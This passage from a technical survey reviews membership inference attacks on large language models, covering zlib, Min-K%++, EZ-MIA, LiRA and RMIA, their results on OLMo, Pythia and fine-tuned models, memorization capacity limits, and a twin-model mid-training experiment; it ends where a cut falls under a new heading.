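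Repetition also complicates the finding on model size. This table gives the AUC of the zlib attack and the number of passes over the mid-training mathematics data, calculated from the composition of the data samples.

| Parameters | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | All stages | Passes over mid-training mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1 |
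| 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 13 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 10 |
| 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 10 |

Averaged over the fifteen unsupervised attacks, the AUC rises from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Shi and colleagues suggest that scale alone may stop making detection easier. However, the number of passes over the mid-training data also stops increasing at 13 billion parameters. For the three larger models, the developers trained several copies separately on this data and averaged their weights, so the number of passes is a total over the copies, and no single copy made ten. Even so, exposure rose with model size and then leveled off, so the experiment cannot show which of the two produced the curve.

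The highest AUCs were on GSM8K, where zlib reached 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 1.00 for the OLMo 3 model of the same size. So a reference-free attack can work very well on some data in a large model trained in the ordinary way. Someone checking whether a mathematics benchmark leaked into a training set has a much better chance of finding out than an author asking about a web page. On web pages and mathematical web pages, Shi and colleagues also tested three models from other developers, two DCLM-Baseline models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and SmolLM2 (1.7 billion). Every attack scored within 0.04 of its result on the OLMo 2 model of similar size.

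ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, meaning that it ranked a random member below a random non-member about 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues explain that the questions share a rigid format, so another question placed in front serves as an example and helps the model predict the members instead of disturbing its predictions. An attacker could reverse the score and get an AUC of 0.90, but only by knowing that the ranking was inverted.

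### Members that do not match

Shi and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark to test the effect of removing the matching. They kept the non-members and picked members at random from the training data, requiring only the same number of texts and tokens. They could do this for seven of the nine kinds of data.

Every unsupervised attack run on both versions changed significantly on three to six of the seven. The largest increase in AUC was 0.42, for an attack that repeatedly refines ReCaLL-style prefixes, and the largest decrease was 0.31, for zlib. Both occurred on mathematical web pages, where the AUC of the plain loss attack rose by 0.29. The mismatched texts therefore made the loss attack look much stronger and the best attack look much weaker.

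A poor result on a mismatched post-hoc split is no more reliable than a good one, and a tester cannot correct for the mismatch by subtracting a fixed amount. This goes beyond the usual criticism that such splits inflate results. Results changed most for attacks based on token probabilities, with eight of the ten changing by at least 0.20 on some kind of data. Attacks that perturb the text, question the model or compare its answers changed by at most 0.12, but most of these were near chance to begin with.

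### Data from post-training

Unlike Shi and colleagues, who had to work with models that others had trained, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) did their own post-training in *WILDTRACE*, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, so they could hold out records at random. They trained one model with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million examples, one with preference tuning on 260,000 pairs, and one with reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. At each stage they set aside 250 records for each of four tasks (mathematics, coding, instruction following and question answering) and drew 250 members per task from the rest. For reinforcement learning, they took members only from prompts that had affected the model's weights.

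The best of nine blind baselines on each task had an average AUC of 0.52 or 0.53. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on one task at a time. The attack reached AUCs of 0.756 to 0.935 on the task in the training data and averaged 0.502 on the other three, so differences between the members' and non-members' text are not enough for the attack to tell them apart.

Of the 13 attacks in the main comparison, Min-K%++ did best, with an average AUC of 0.558, although it trails Min-K% on OLMo-Detect. Its average combines quite different results:

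| Stage | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.758 |
| Preference tuning | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.473 | 0.544 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.545 | 0.462 | 0.508 | 0.491 |

With 250 records on each side, the standard error is about 0.026, and nearly all the results in the lower two rows are compatible with chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the example's text, which the scores measure. Preference tuning raises the probability of one answer relative to another, and reinforcement learning rewards answers the model generates itself.

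The last row contrasts with the AUC of 0.90 for GSM8K prompts in OLMo-Detect. Mid-training would explain the difference, since it had already trained OLMo 2 to predict the text of the GSM8K questions. If so, reinforcement learning by itself leaves little trace of its prompts that these scores can detect, and the 0.90 measures leakage from mid-training.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the fine-tuning set from 20,000 to two million examples, keeping the members the same. The AUC of one attack, which uses the entropy of the model's predictions, fell from 0.927 with 20,000 examples to 0.517 with one million. We can therefore infer little about a commercial model's post-training data from a small fine-tuning experiment. Likewise, the weak results at two million examples don't show that a company can safely fine-tune a model on a few thousand customer records.

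Public models can correct for the difficulty of an example with little extra compute. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted a score computed with a small Llama model, the loss-based attack's average AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.92 with 100,000 training examples, and from 0.62 to 0.74 with one million. The Llama model worked slightly better than the exact base model they had started from, even though it came from a different developer.

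The AUC also doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to choose a threshold. On a model fine-tuned for five passes over 10,000 examples, a loss threshold chosen with 50 known members and 50 known non-members from the coding task classified coding records with 70.4% accuracy. A threshold chosen with mathematics records was 51.5% accurate, barely better than guessing. Duan and colleagues saw a similar failure on Pythia, where a loss threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on recent Wikipedia articles gave 9.8% on the Pile's own non-members.

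### Strong results on fine-tuned models

Some recent papers report much higher scores for attacks on models fine-tuned on small data sets. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) proposes one such attack, EZ-MIA. It trains no model but needs the public base model from which the target was fine-tuned, so it lies between reference-free attacks and attacks that train reference models.

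The attack looks only at positions where the target's top guess is wrong. Let δᵢ be the log-probability of the correct token under the target minus its log-probability under the base model. The score is

EZ(x) = (sum of the positive δᵢ) / (sum of the sizes of the negative δᵢ),

taken over those error positions. A high ratio means that fine-tuning mostly pushed the correct tokens up, which suggests a member.

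Errors are useful because training on a text changes the model's scores for badly predicted tokens most. For each token, a training step raises the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 0.95 when it is 0.05. Measurements on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text agree with this. At positions where the model made an error, the correct token had moved up the model's ranking in 69.1% of cases for members and 51.8% for non-members. At positions that the model predicted correctly, the figures were 32.1% and 27.8%.

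Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the target models themselves. They took separate sets of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each data set and cut every text to 128 tokens. On GPT-2 with the Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.984 and identified 66.3% of the members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 4.1% for the loss attack, 5.3% for zlib and 2.7% for Min-K%++. The purely reference-free scores identified few members with confidence, even though the model was small and had trained for up to three epochs.

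The way of fine-tuning mattered enormously. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while LoRA, a cheaper and very common method, freezes them and trains a small set of added parameters. These results are for news articles from the XSum data set:

| Model | Full fine-tuning: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
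| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

The main comparison has no blind baseline, but the attack's near-chance score on GPT-2 with LoRA partly makes up for this. A large difference between the two sets of articles would probably have raised that score too. The high scores under full fine-tuning are therefore very likely due to real leakage, at least on this data set. The LoRA results come from a single configuration, whose protection weakens as the models get larger.

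The attack does not need repeated passes over the data in this setting. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, with articles of their natural length, it caught 54.1% of the members at an FPR of 1% after one pass and 90.2% after three. The attack probably works so well after one pass because the data set is small, so each article makes up a far larger share of training than it would in pre-training. Ilić and colleagues report that the attack weakens gradually as the number of members grows from 10,000 to 250,000, but even 250,000 is only about an eighth of the supervised fine-tuning set in WildTrace. They did not test the attack on pre-training data, where they expect a much weaker signal.

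## Attacks with reference models, and how results change with scale

EZ-MIA uses the public base model as its reference, which shows how well the target predicted a text before fine-tuning. A model that has only been pre-trained has no earlier version to compare against, so an attacker has to train similar models to find out how well it would have predicted a text without training on it. For large language models, this training is so expensive that almost no one can run the strongest attacks.

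### What a reference model adds

Suppose a target model has a loss of 0.50 on a nursery rhyme and 1.95 on a blog post. The loss attack ranks the rhyme as more likely to be a member. But suppose similar models trained on neither text average 0.50 on the rhyme and 2.10 on the post. The rhyme is easy even for models that didn't train on it, so the target's low loss is no evidence of membership. The target's loss on the post is 0.15 lower than the other models' average, which is what training on the post would cause.

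Zlib and the other reference-free scores try to estimate this difficulty from the text or the target, while reference models measure it directly. But models built in the same way have slightly different losses on the same text, because they start from different random weights and train on different data in a different order. A target loss 0.15 below their average is strong evidence of membership if their losses usually agree to within 0.05, but weak evidence if they often differ by 0.20. The attacker therefore needs more than one reference model, to estimate the spread as well as the average.

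### LiRA step by step

LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced together with their case for low false-positive rates, estimates both. In the form used for language models it goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws a pool of records from the population that the target's training data came from.
2. The attacker trains many reference models with the target's recipe, each on a random half of the pool. For any record x, about half of the models trained on it (the IN models) and half did not (the OUT models).
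3. The attacker computes each reference model's score s on x, here the loss with the sign reversed.
4. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores.
5. The attacker computes the target's score on x and divides its density under the first distribution by its density under the second: Λ(x) = p_IN(s) / p_OUT(s).
6. If Λ(x) is above a threshold, the attacker flags x as a member. The threshold is set so that only a chosen share of known non-members, such as 1%, exceeds it.

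Because each model is trained on a random half of the pool, one set of 128 models gives about 64 IN models and 64 OUT models for every record in the pool. The attacker trains the models once and can then test millions of records.

In the example of the blog post, let the IN scores have a mean of −2.00 and the OUT scores a mean of −2.10, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. The target's score of −1.95 is half a standard deviation above the IN mean and one and a half above the OUT mean, so

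Λ = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−1.5²/2) = e^((2.25 − 0.25)/2) = e¹ ≈ 2.7.

The target's score is 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the post as if it did not, which is modest evidence of membership. For the rhyme, the IN mean is −0.48 and the OUT mean is −0.50, so the ratio is 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. If the IN and OUT means were one standard deviation apart for every text, as they are for the post, LiRA would have an AUC of 0.76 and catch about 9% of members at an FPR of 1%.

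The example also shows why the attack needs so many models. With one model of each kind, the error in the estimated gap between the two means is about 0.14, which is more than the gap itself. With 64 of each, the error is about 0.02.

The procedure above is the online version. The attacker must have x before training the reference models, and must train more of them to test a record obtained later. The offline version uses only OUT models to estimate how often a model that never trained on x would score as high as the target does. For the blog post, the estimate is about 7%. The attacker can use the same OUT models for any record they were not trained on, but can't estimate from them how much training on x would change the score.

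### RMIA and cheaper substitutes

The inventors of RMIA, the Robust Membership Inference Attack, designed it to work with as few as one or two reference models. The attacker first divides the target's score on x by the average score of the reference models:

α(x) = s(target, x) / average of s(reference, x).

Here s must be a quantity that is higher when the model predicts the text better, such as the text's probability. The attacker also computes the ratio α for a large set Z of other texts from the population. The membership score is the share of texts z in Z for which α(x)/α(z) is at least a threshold γ, usually close to 1. Suppose the target gives x a probability 1.2 times the reference average, and 9,300 of 10,000 comparison texts have a lower ratio. With γ = 1, x scores 0.93. The comparison texts partly make up for the missing reference models because they show how large these ratios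 usually are for this target.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the conference version of the study by Hayes and colleagues, compares LiRA and RMIA on a model with 140 million parameters. With four IN models and four OUT models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64 of each, LiRA had 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. RMIA stopped improving at around 16 IN models, where the two were about level. LiRA did slightly better with only one or two IN models, although RMIA's inventors recommend it for that range. In an offline test on a much smaller model, RMIA had both a higher AUC and a higher TPR at low FPRs.

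RMIA also has trouble at very low false-positive rates. With 10,000 comparison texts, the score can take only about 10,000 different values, so many texts tie at the top and the attacker cannot set a threshold for a false-positive rate much below 0.01%. Using more comparison texts helps, but each one adds a comparison for every record tested.

Other methods don't use copies of the target. In quantile regression, the attacker collects records known to be outside the training data and trains one model to predict, from a record's content, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. The attacker then flags any record that scores higher. This corrects for the difficulty of a text and requires training only one model, which is often small. But it corrects only for what the regression can learn from the text. If the known non-members are newer than the candidates, the attack also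 has the usual problem with post-hoc splits, where differences between time periods can be mistaken for signs of membership.

Developers auditing their own models can also record each example's loss during training and use its changes to predict which examples a strong attack would identify. This requires no reference models, but outsiders can't use it, and it works better for classifiers trained over many passes through their data than for language models trained on most pages only once.

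The substitute that takes the least compute is a model someone else has already trained. Duan and colleagues used a second public language model this way on Wikipedia articles, with a modest gain over the loss alone. A borrowed model trained on different data with a different recipe may have a high loss on a text for reasons unrelated to the target. It may also have been trained on the text, which hides the difference between the two models' losses that the attacker is looking for.

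### Four thousand language models

Almost none of the attacks that gave near-chance results on Pythia and OLMo used a reference model trained for the purpose. The results could therefore mean that large language models retain little about individual texts, or that the attacks were weak. To distinguish these explanations, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on over 4,000 language models that they trained on subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and had between 10 million and one billion parameters. The largest training sets had about 50 million records, while earlier studies with strong attacks used fewer than 100,000.

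They first tested how many reference models the attack needs, using a 140-million-parameter model trained on seven million records. Going from one to eight IN models raised the AUC by 13%, from eight to 64 by another 8%, and from 128 to 256 by only 0.2%. The AUC never reached 0.7. They settled on 128 reference models in total for most of the later experiments.

The choice of score mattered about as much as the number of models. On this model, LiRA had an AUC of 0.678 when it used the loss and 0.576 when it used the logits. The AUC ranged only from 0.660 to 0.676 across changes to the learning-rate schedule, weight decay and clipping. Removing about 14 million near-duplicates from the 365 million records in C4 lowered the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.680.

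Each model in the main comparison was trained for one pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio follows the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 estimate of how much data makes the best use of a given amount of computation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.9 billion | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
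| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

Every AUC is above chance but below 0.7. A strong enough attack can therefore find a signal in models that saw each text once, but the signal is weak, so both explanations for the earlier failures are partly right.

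The AUC in the table rises up to 85 million parameters, changes little up to 302 million, drops sharply at 489 million, recovers at 604 million and drops again at about one billion. This does not show that larger models are safer. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs matter, and that a different rule for choosing the number of tokens might give a smoother curve. In another of their experiments, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 rather than 0.678 after its first pass over seven million records, which they attribute to variation between runs and a substantially different learning rate. This difference of 0.105 on the same architecture is nearly as large as the gap between the 604-million and 489-million-parameter models, so one should be careful about reading a trend into eight points.

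Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve in this setting. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it hasn't been proven. LiRA reduces each text to one number, its average loss, and an attack that applied the same method to the loss on individual tokens might do better. The difference between the two scores they tried shows that the choice of score matters.

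### More passes, more data, larger models

The AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary conditions. Of the changes tested to raise it, repeated passes over the training data had the largest effect. Training the 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over the same seven million records raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. With about 500,000 records, it rose much faster, from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and LiRA was almost perfect from the thirteenth pass on.

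The smaller of these experiments is deliberately unrealistic for pre-training, but it resembles fine-tuning on a modest data set and is consistent with the high scores that Ilić and colleagues report for fine-tuning. For pre-training, the first few passes matter most, because developers now reuse their best data several times. A single-pass result is therefore a poor guide to leakage from a curated mathematics collection that the model has seen seven times.

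A second pass over the training data clearly raised the attack's AUC on the 44-million-parameter model, but the attack caught fewer members at very low false-positive rates than it had after one pass. The ten-pass experiment showed the same pattern. Repetition made members easier to distinguish on average without improving the attacker's most confident guesses.

The effect of data size is less simple. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one pass on between 50,000 and 10 million records. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about one million records and was below 0.7 at both ends. The smallest training sets might be expected to leak most, since each record makes up a larger share of them, but the AUC was probably low there because the models had hardly trained. They processed 128 records at a time, so 50,000 records amount to about 390 training steps, too few for a model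 to learn much.

They also held the data fixed at 8.3 million records and varied the model from 10 million to about one billion parameters, with 16 target models per size. This time, the attack identified more members in larger models at every false-positive rate (FPR) they examined. Attack performance also varied more between target models as size increased, especially at low FPRs. The attack failed completely at low FPRs against one of the largest targets, although its AUC was similar to that for the others.

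The experiments suggest that the number of parameters matters mainly in relation to the amount of data. Training every model in a family on the same corpus resembles the fixed-data experiment, so the larger models should leak more. Shi and colleagues found that leakage rose gradually with model size in OLMo 2, which is consistent with this, though the larger models had also trained on some of the data more times.

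### Which texts the attack finds

An average over millions of texts hides large differences between them. For the 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues compared how confidently LiRA identified each member with when the model had trained on it. For texts seen during most of the run, the average confidence was close to 50%, so the attack could hardly tell that they were members. It was higher for texts from the last batches because the model had had less time to overwrite what it learned from them. This agrees with what Duan and colleagues saw on Pythia checkpoints.

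The 1,000 members that LiRA identified with the most confidence also tended to be longer than the 1,000 it misclassified with the most confidence. They contained more words that are rare in other documents and more characters that the model's vocabulary could not represent. A long document full of unusual names is therefore at greater risk than its share of the corpus would suggest.

Even a very high LiRA score leaves membership uncertain. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores on this model, 713 were members. Half of all candidates were members, so a score in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. If 1% of candidates were members, the same increase in odds would mean that about 2% of records with such scores were members. Hardly any of the 1,000 records could be extracted from the model, which is relevant to whether a membership score predicts other kinds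 of leakage.

### Whether a retrained model would give the same answer

If the order of the training data affects which texts stand out, retraining a model on the same data in a different order should change which members an attacker catches. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so records, changing only the random seed that sets the order. They attacked all the copies with one set of 128 reference models. The AUC was stable at 0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

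They then looked at the individual decisions. If θ is the share of copies on which the attack calls a text a member, two randomly chosen copies give different answers with probability

flip(x) = 2θ(1 − θ).

The flip rate is 0 if all copies agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. With the threshold set for an FPR of 2%, 18.4% of members had a flip rate that a statistical test could not distinguish from 0.5. For these members, roughly 41% to 59% of the copies answered "member". A wider group, 39.8% of members, had a flip rate of at least 0.4, which means that between 28% and 72% of the copies answered "member". At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correctly identified members had answers no more stable than a coin flip.

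A text that the attack flags in about half of the retrained models is almost certainly a member, because only 0.03% of the non-members in this experiment had decisions that split so evenly. Hayes and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a positive answer for such a text carries about as much weight as a coin toss. Even a flag from a single model is evidence of membership if the attack flags only 2% of non-members, since a fair coin would flag half of them. The flip rate does show that a negative result is weak reassurance. A person's record may escape detection in one model and be detectable in the next version, even if the developer changes only the order of the data.

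The result also affects how a tester can describe a finding. "The attack identified this record in this model" can be true of a lucky hit, but a tester needs several training runs to support the claim that "this record is vulnerable when a developer trains this way." Similar questions apply to LiRA's repeatability on image classifiers, and a developer auditing a large model can rarely afford the training runs needed to answer them.

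### A scaling law for the loss attack

Hayes and colleagues varied model size, data and training passes but did not fit a formula to the results. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) fitted one for the plain loss attack. They measure a model's memory of a text in bits. A model that gives a text probability p can be used to compress it to −log₂ p bits, so a better prediction means a shorter code. Some of the saving comes from general knowledge, such as grammar or arithmetic. To exclude it, they compare the code length under the target with the code length under a reference model that stands for general knowledge. They call the remaining saving unintended memorization. The comparison resembles LiRA's, but uses a single large reference model trained on much more data.

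"How much do language models memorize?" measures how much a model can hold by training small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, and each holds exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The total amount memorized grew with the data until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the ceiling only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter on average.

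They then trained models on deduplicated web text and ran the loss attack. Once the data outgrow a model's capacity, the model has to share that capacity between more and more texts, and the attack weakens. The fitted law is

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))),

where r is the size of the data divided by the model's capacity and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For very small r the value is about 1, and for very large r it is 0.5. The paper prints r the other way up, as capacity divided by data, but with the fitted constants that version would approach 1 as the data grow, contrary to the stated result.

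To test the law, Morris and colleagues chose data sets for which it predicted a given score, trained GPT-2 models of two sizes on them, and ran the attack. At 64 tokens per sequence, the data sets contain the following numbers of tokens per parameter.

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
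| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

The law correctly predicts the direction and rough position of the decline at a size well beyond that of the small models used to fit it. Its precise values are less reliable. Only two of the six predictions are within 1.5 points and one is off by more than nine, although Morris and colleagues describe them as generally within 1.5.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. On a balanced test set, flipping a coin gives an F1 of 0.5, but calling every text a member gives 0.67. An F1 near 0.5 is therefore best read as no better than guessing, and it cannot be converted into an AUC.

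At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hayes and colleagues used, the same curve gives an AUC of 0.500, but LiRA reached AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699. These findings are compatible because the law applies to an attack that does not correct for the difficulty of a text. As Morris and colleagues stress, it also applies to the average text, so long, unusual, repeated or recent texts may be exceptions. The law is therefore a good reason to expect the loss attack to fail on modern models, but it does not rule out every attack.

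The capacity estimate is more informative about stronger attacks. The total number of bits memorized from all texts cannot exceed the model's capacity, so dividing 3.6 bits per parameter by the number of training tokens per parameter gives a rough ceiling on the average number of bits memorized per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Average bits available per 1,000 tokens of training text |
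|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Hayes and colleagues | 1.018 billion | 20 | 180 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | up to 180 | 20 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | up to 840 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1,900 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 4,000 | 1 |

OLMo 2 1B trained on 200 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest model in the LiRA experiments, and it can store at most about one bit of information about the average page of 1,000 tokens. The true average is lower, because this limit assumes that the model uses all its capacity to store individual texts and none for general knowledge. Even a perfect attack could therefore reveal little about the average page.

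It is still uncertain whether LiRA would fall to chance on such a model. Its success depends on the gap between the IN and OUT scores relative to their spread. The capacity argument limits the gap, but the spread may also narrow as models train on more data and their outputs become more similar, and only an experiment can show which shrinks faster.

ICAS, a 2025 attack on models that generate a picture piece by piece, as a language model generates text, became more successful as the models grew. This would still be consistent with the law of Morris and colleagues if the larger generators trained on the same pictures as the smaller ones, since capacity would then grow while the data did not. It would also match the fixed-data experiment of Hayes and colleagues. The result is weak evidence about language models whose developers increase the data at least as fast as the parameters.

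### The cost of closing the gap

Running LiRA on a current model is the obvious way to settle the question, but it would require training on far more tokens than Hayes and colleagues used. For their largest model, they trained 128 reference models on 20.4 billion tokens each, or about 2.6 trillion in total. OLMo 2 1B, which has about the same number of parameters, was pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, so training 128 copies of it would take about 500 trillion.

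Larger models also take more computation to train, because the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Training 128 copies of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.9 trillion tokens each would take about 9,000 times as much computation as the largest set of reference models that Hayes and colleagues trained. Using eight IN models instead of 64 would cut this computation by a factor of eight, and on Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model it would have lowered the AUC by about 7%. But using fewer reference models would hurt the attack more on a target with a weaker signal, because the error in the estimated gap would be larger relative to the gap.

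Above one billion parameters, the evidence on pre-training data comes almost entirely from cheaper attacks:

- Shi and colleagues ran reference-free attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters.
- Duan and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, using one borrowed model as a reference.
- Morris and colleagues went up to 1.56 billion parameters, with the loss attack alone and far fewer tokens per parameter than current models have.

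Attacks that use a comparison model work well on fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, but there the attacker does not have to train the comparison model. None of these experiments can replace a test on a large pre-trained model with many reference models trained for the purpose. The near-chance results at 7 or 12 billion parameters therefore do not rule out a signal that LiRA would detect. Where LiRA reaches an AUC of 0.55, as it did on the billion-parameter model of Hayes and colleagues, a loss attack might reach only 0.50 or 0.51.

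A tester could save most of the compute by attacking only one stage of training. If all reference models start from the same checkpoint and differ only in what they see afterwards, the tester doesn't have to repeat pre-training. Olmo 3's mid-training uses 100 billion tokens, so 128 copies of that stage would take 12.8 trillion, about twice as many as its pre-training. That is still a lot of compute, but a developer could manage it. Banaei and colleagues used only one twin model as the reference for one stage of OLMo 2 1B's training.

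## What one document leaves in a model, and what a collection leaves

Banaei and colleagues needed to train only one new model because the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which develops OLMo, has published the checkpoint where mid-training began, the training data and their order, and finished runs with three random seeds. They used AI2's run with seed 42 as the counterfactual model.

### The run and its twin

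The stage has 23,852 training steps, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt AI2's data order from the seed and gave the new model the same chunks at every step, except that they replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks with their own documents. These documents make up 0.135% of the tokens. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The main results concern the 4,832 pairs whose inserted document was new to the model and went in once: 2,232 pairs of arXiv papers, 1,600 of Wikipedia pages and 1,000 of StackExchange posts.

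Let L(d) be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to document d, which is the loss with the sign reversed. The gain of a document is

gain(d) = L(d) under the new model − L(d) under the twin.

If the training data included d but not its partner d′, gain(d) − gain(d′) is the effect of membership for that pair, because anything else that changed both gains equally cancels out.

### A clear average and unclear documents

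The effect averaged 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, so one exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs. If insertion did nothing, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Banaei and colleagues therefore flipped the signs of the differences at random 100,000 times, and the average never reached the observed value.

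The differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than their mean. Over 4,832 pairs this hardly matters, because the standard error of the mean is only 0.0004. For a single document it matters a great deal, and an attacker usually has no matched partner either. She has to choose a threshold that only 1% of non-members exceed. The partners that stayed out also gained, by 0.0243 on average with a standard deviation of 0.0286. If their gains followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be about

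0.0243 + 2.33 × 0.0286 ≈ 0.091.

The average member gained about 0.046, half of that. By the same approximation, about 6% of members would pass. The measured TPR is lower, at 3.8%, partly because arXiv papers left out of training gained more than other non-members and raised the threshold. The attack therefore misses 96% of members, even though its AUC is 0.767 and the average effect is beyond doubt.

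Precision is poor when few of the tested documents are members. If 0.2% are members, roughly the share of chunks that Banaei and colleagues replaced, only 0.8% of the flagged documents are members. Banaei and colleagues also tried to list members while keeping the expected share of non-members on the list to at most 5%. Even when half the candidates were members, the plain comparison with the twin could not identify any.

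Dividing each document's gain by its estimated standard error helps somewhat. This standardized score accounts for the average being noisier over a few hundred tokens than over ten thousand. It raises the TPR to 8.8% at an FPR of 1%, and from 0.19% to 2.94% at an FPR of 0.1%. It also favors long documents, and 399 of the 427 members it detected were arXiv papers. On the lists, it identified about 54 of the 4,832 members, along with three non-members.

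A separate threshold for each kind of document changes the picture more. This table uses the plain gain again:

| Kind of document | Pairs | Average effect | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 1,000 | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Older Wikipedia pages missing from the training snapshot | 600 | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| New Wikipedia pages | 1,000 | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
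| arXiv papers | 1,982 | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Opening parts of arXiv papers | 250 | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

The average effects are similar, so they do not explain the differences in AUC. StackExchange posts are short and often formulaic, and their gains vary less, so an effect of the same size is easier to detect. The TPRs are rough because only a few non-members determine each threshold. The attacker must also know what kind of document she has and have non-members of the same kind. Even then, a TPR of 52% gives a precision of only about 9% at a base rate of 0.2%.

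Scoring more text from the same document soon stops improving membership inference. On arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and scoring the rest of each paper added 0.003. For these papers, noise from individual tokens accounts for only 9% of the variance between pairs. Most of the remaining variance comes from differences in how far whole documents moved, which a longer excerpt does not average away.

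### What the attacker compares against

No outsider has the twin. Banaei and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with three weaker kinds of access:

| Reference | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR with the standardized score | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss attack) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – | – |
| The published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 87 |
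| A model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 13 |

Without a reference, the scores are only slightly better than chance on documents matched for difficulty. A variant of zlib, the best unsupervised attack on OLMo-Detect, had an AUC of 0.517. The best AUC was 0.566, for a statistic that compares each token's log-probability with its expected value under the model at that position. Min-K%++, which makes the same correction, had an AUC of 0.559, while Min-K%, which doesn't, had 0.527. The correction seems to matter more than selecting the least likely tokens, though the uncertainty ranges of the two best scores overlap.

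The published checkpoint is a weak reference because it predates the whole stage, so the model's improvement on a document since then reflects both that document and 50 billion other tokens. A retrained model has seen those other tokens too. Banaei and colleagues used AI2's run with seed 42069 as the retrained reference, and it recovered 92% of the twin's advantage over chance. Two runs that differ only in data order are evidently very similar. On text that neither had trained on, their scores differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075.

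This result would help an attacker who can run the stage once, but it is an upper bound because AI2's run used exactly the right data mixture, which an outsider would have to reconstruct. An attacker with many retrained models could run a full LiRA attack. When there is only one retrained model and every document is assumed to have the same spread, the offline version of LiRA ranks documents exactly as the plain difference does, so Banaei and colleagues did not test it separately.

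### Documents that moved without going in

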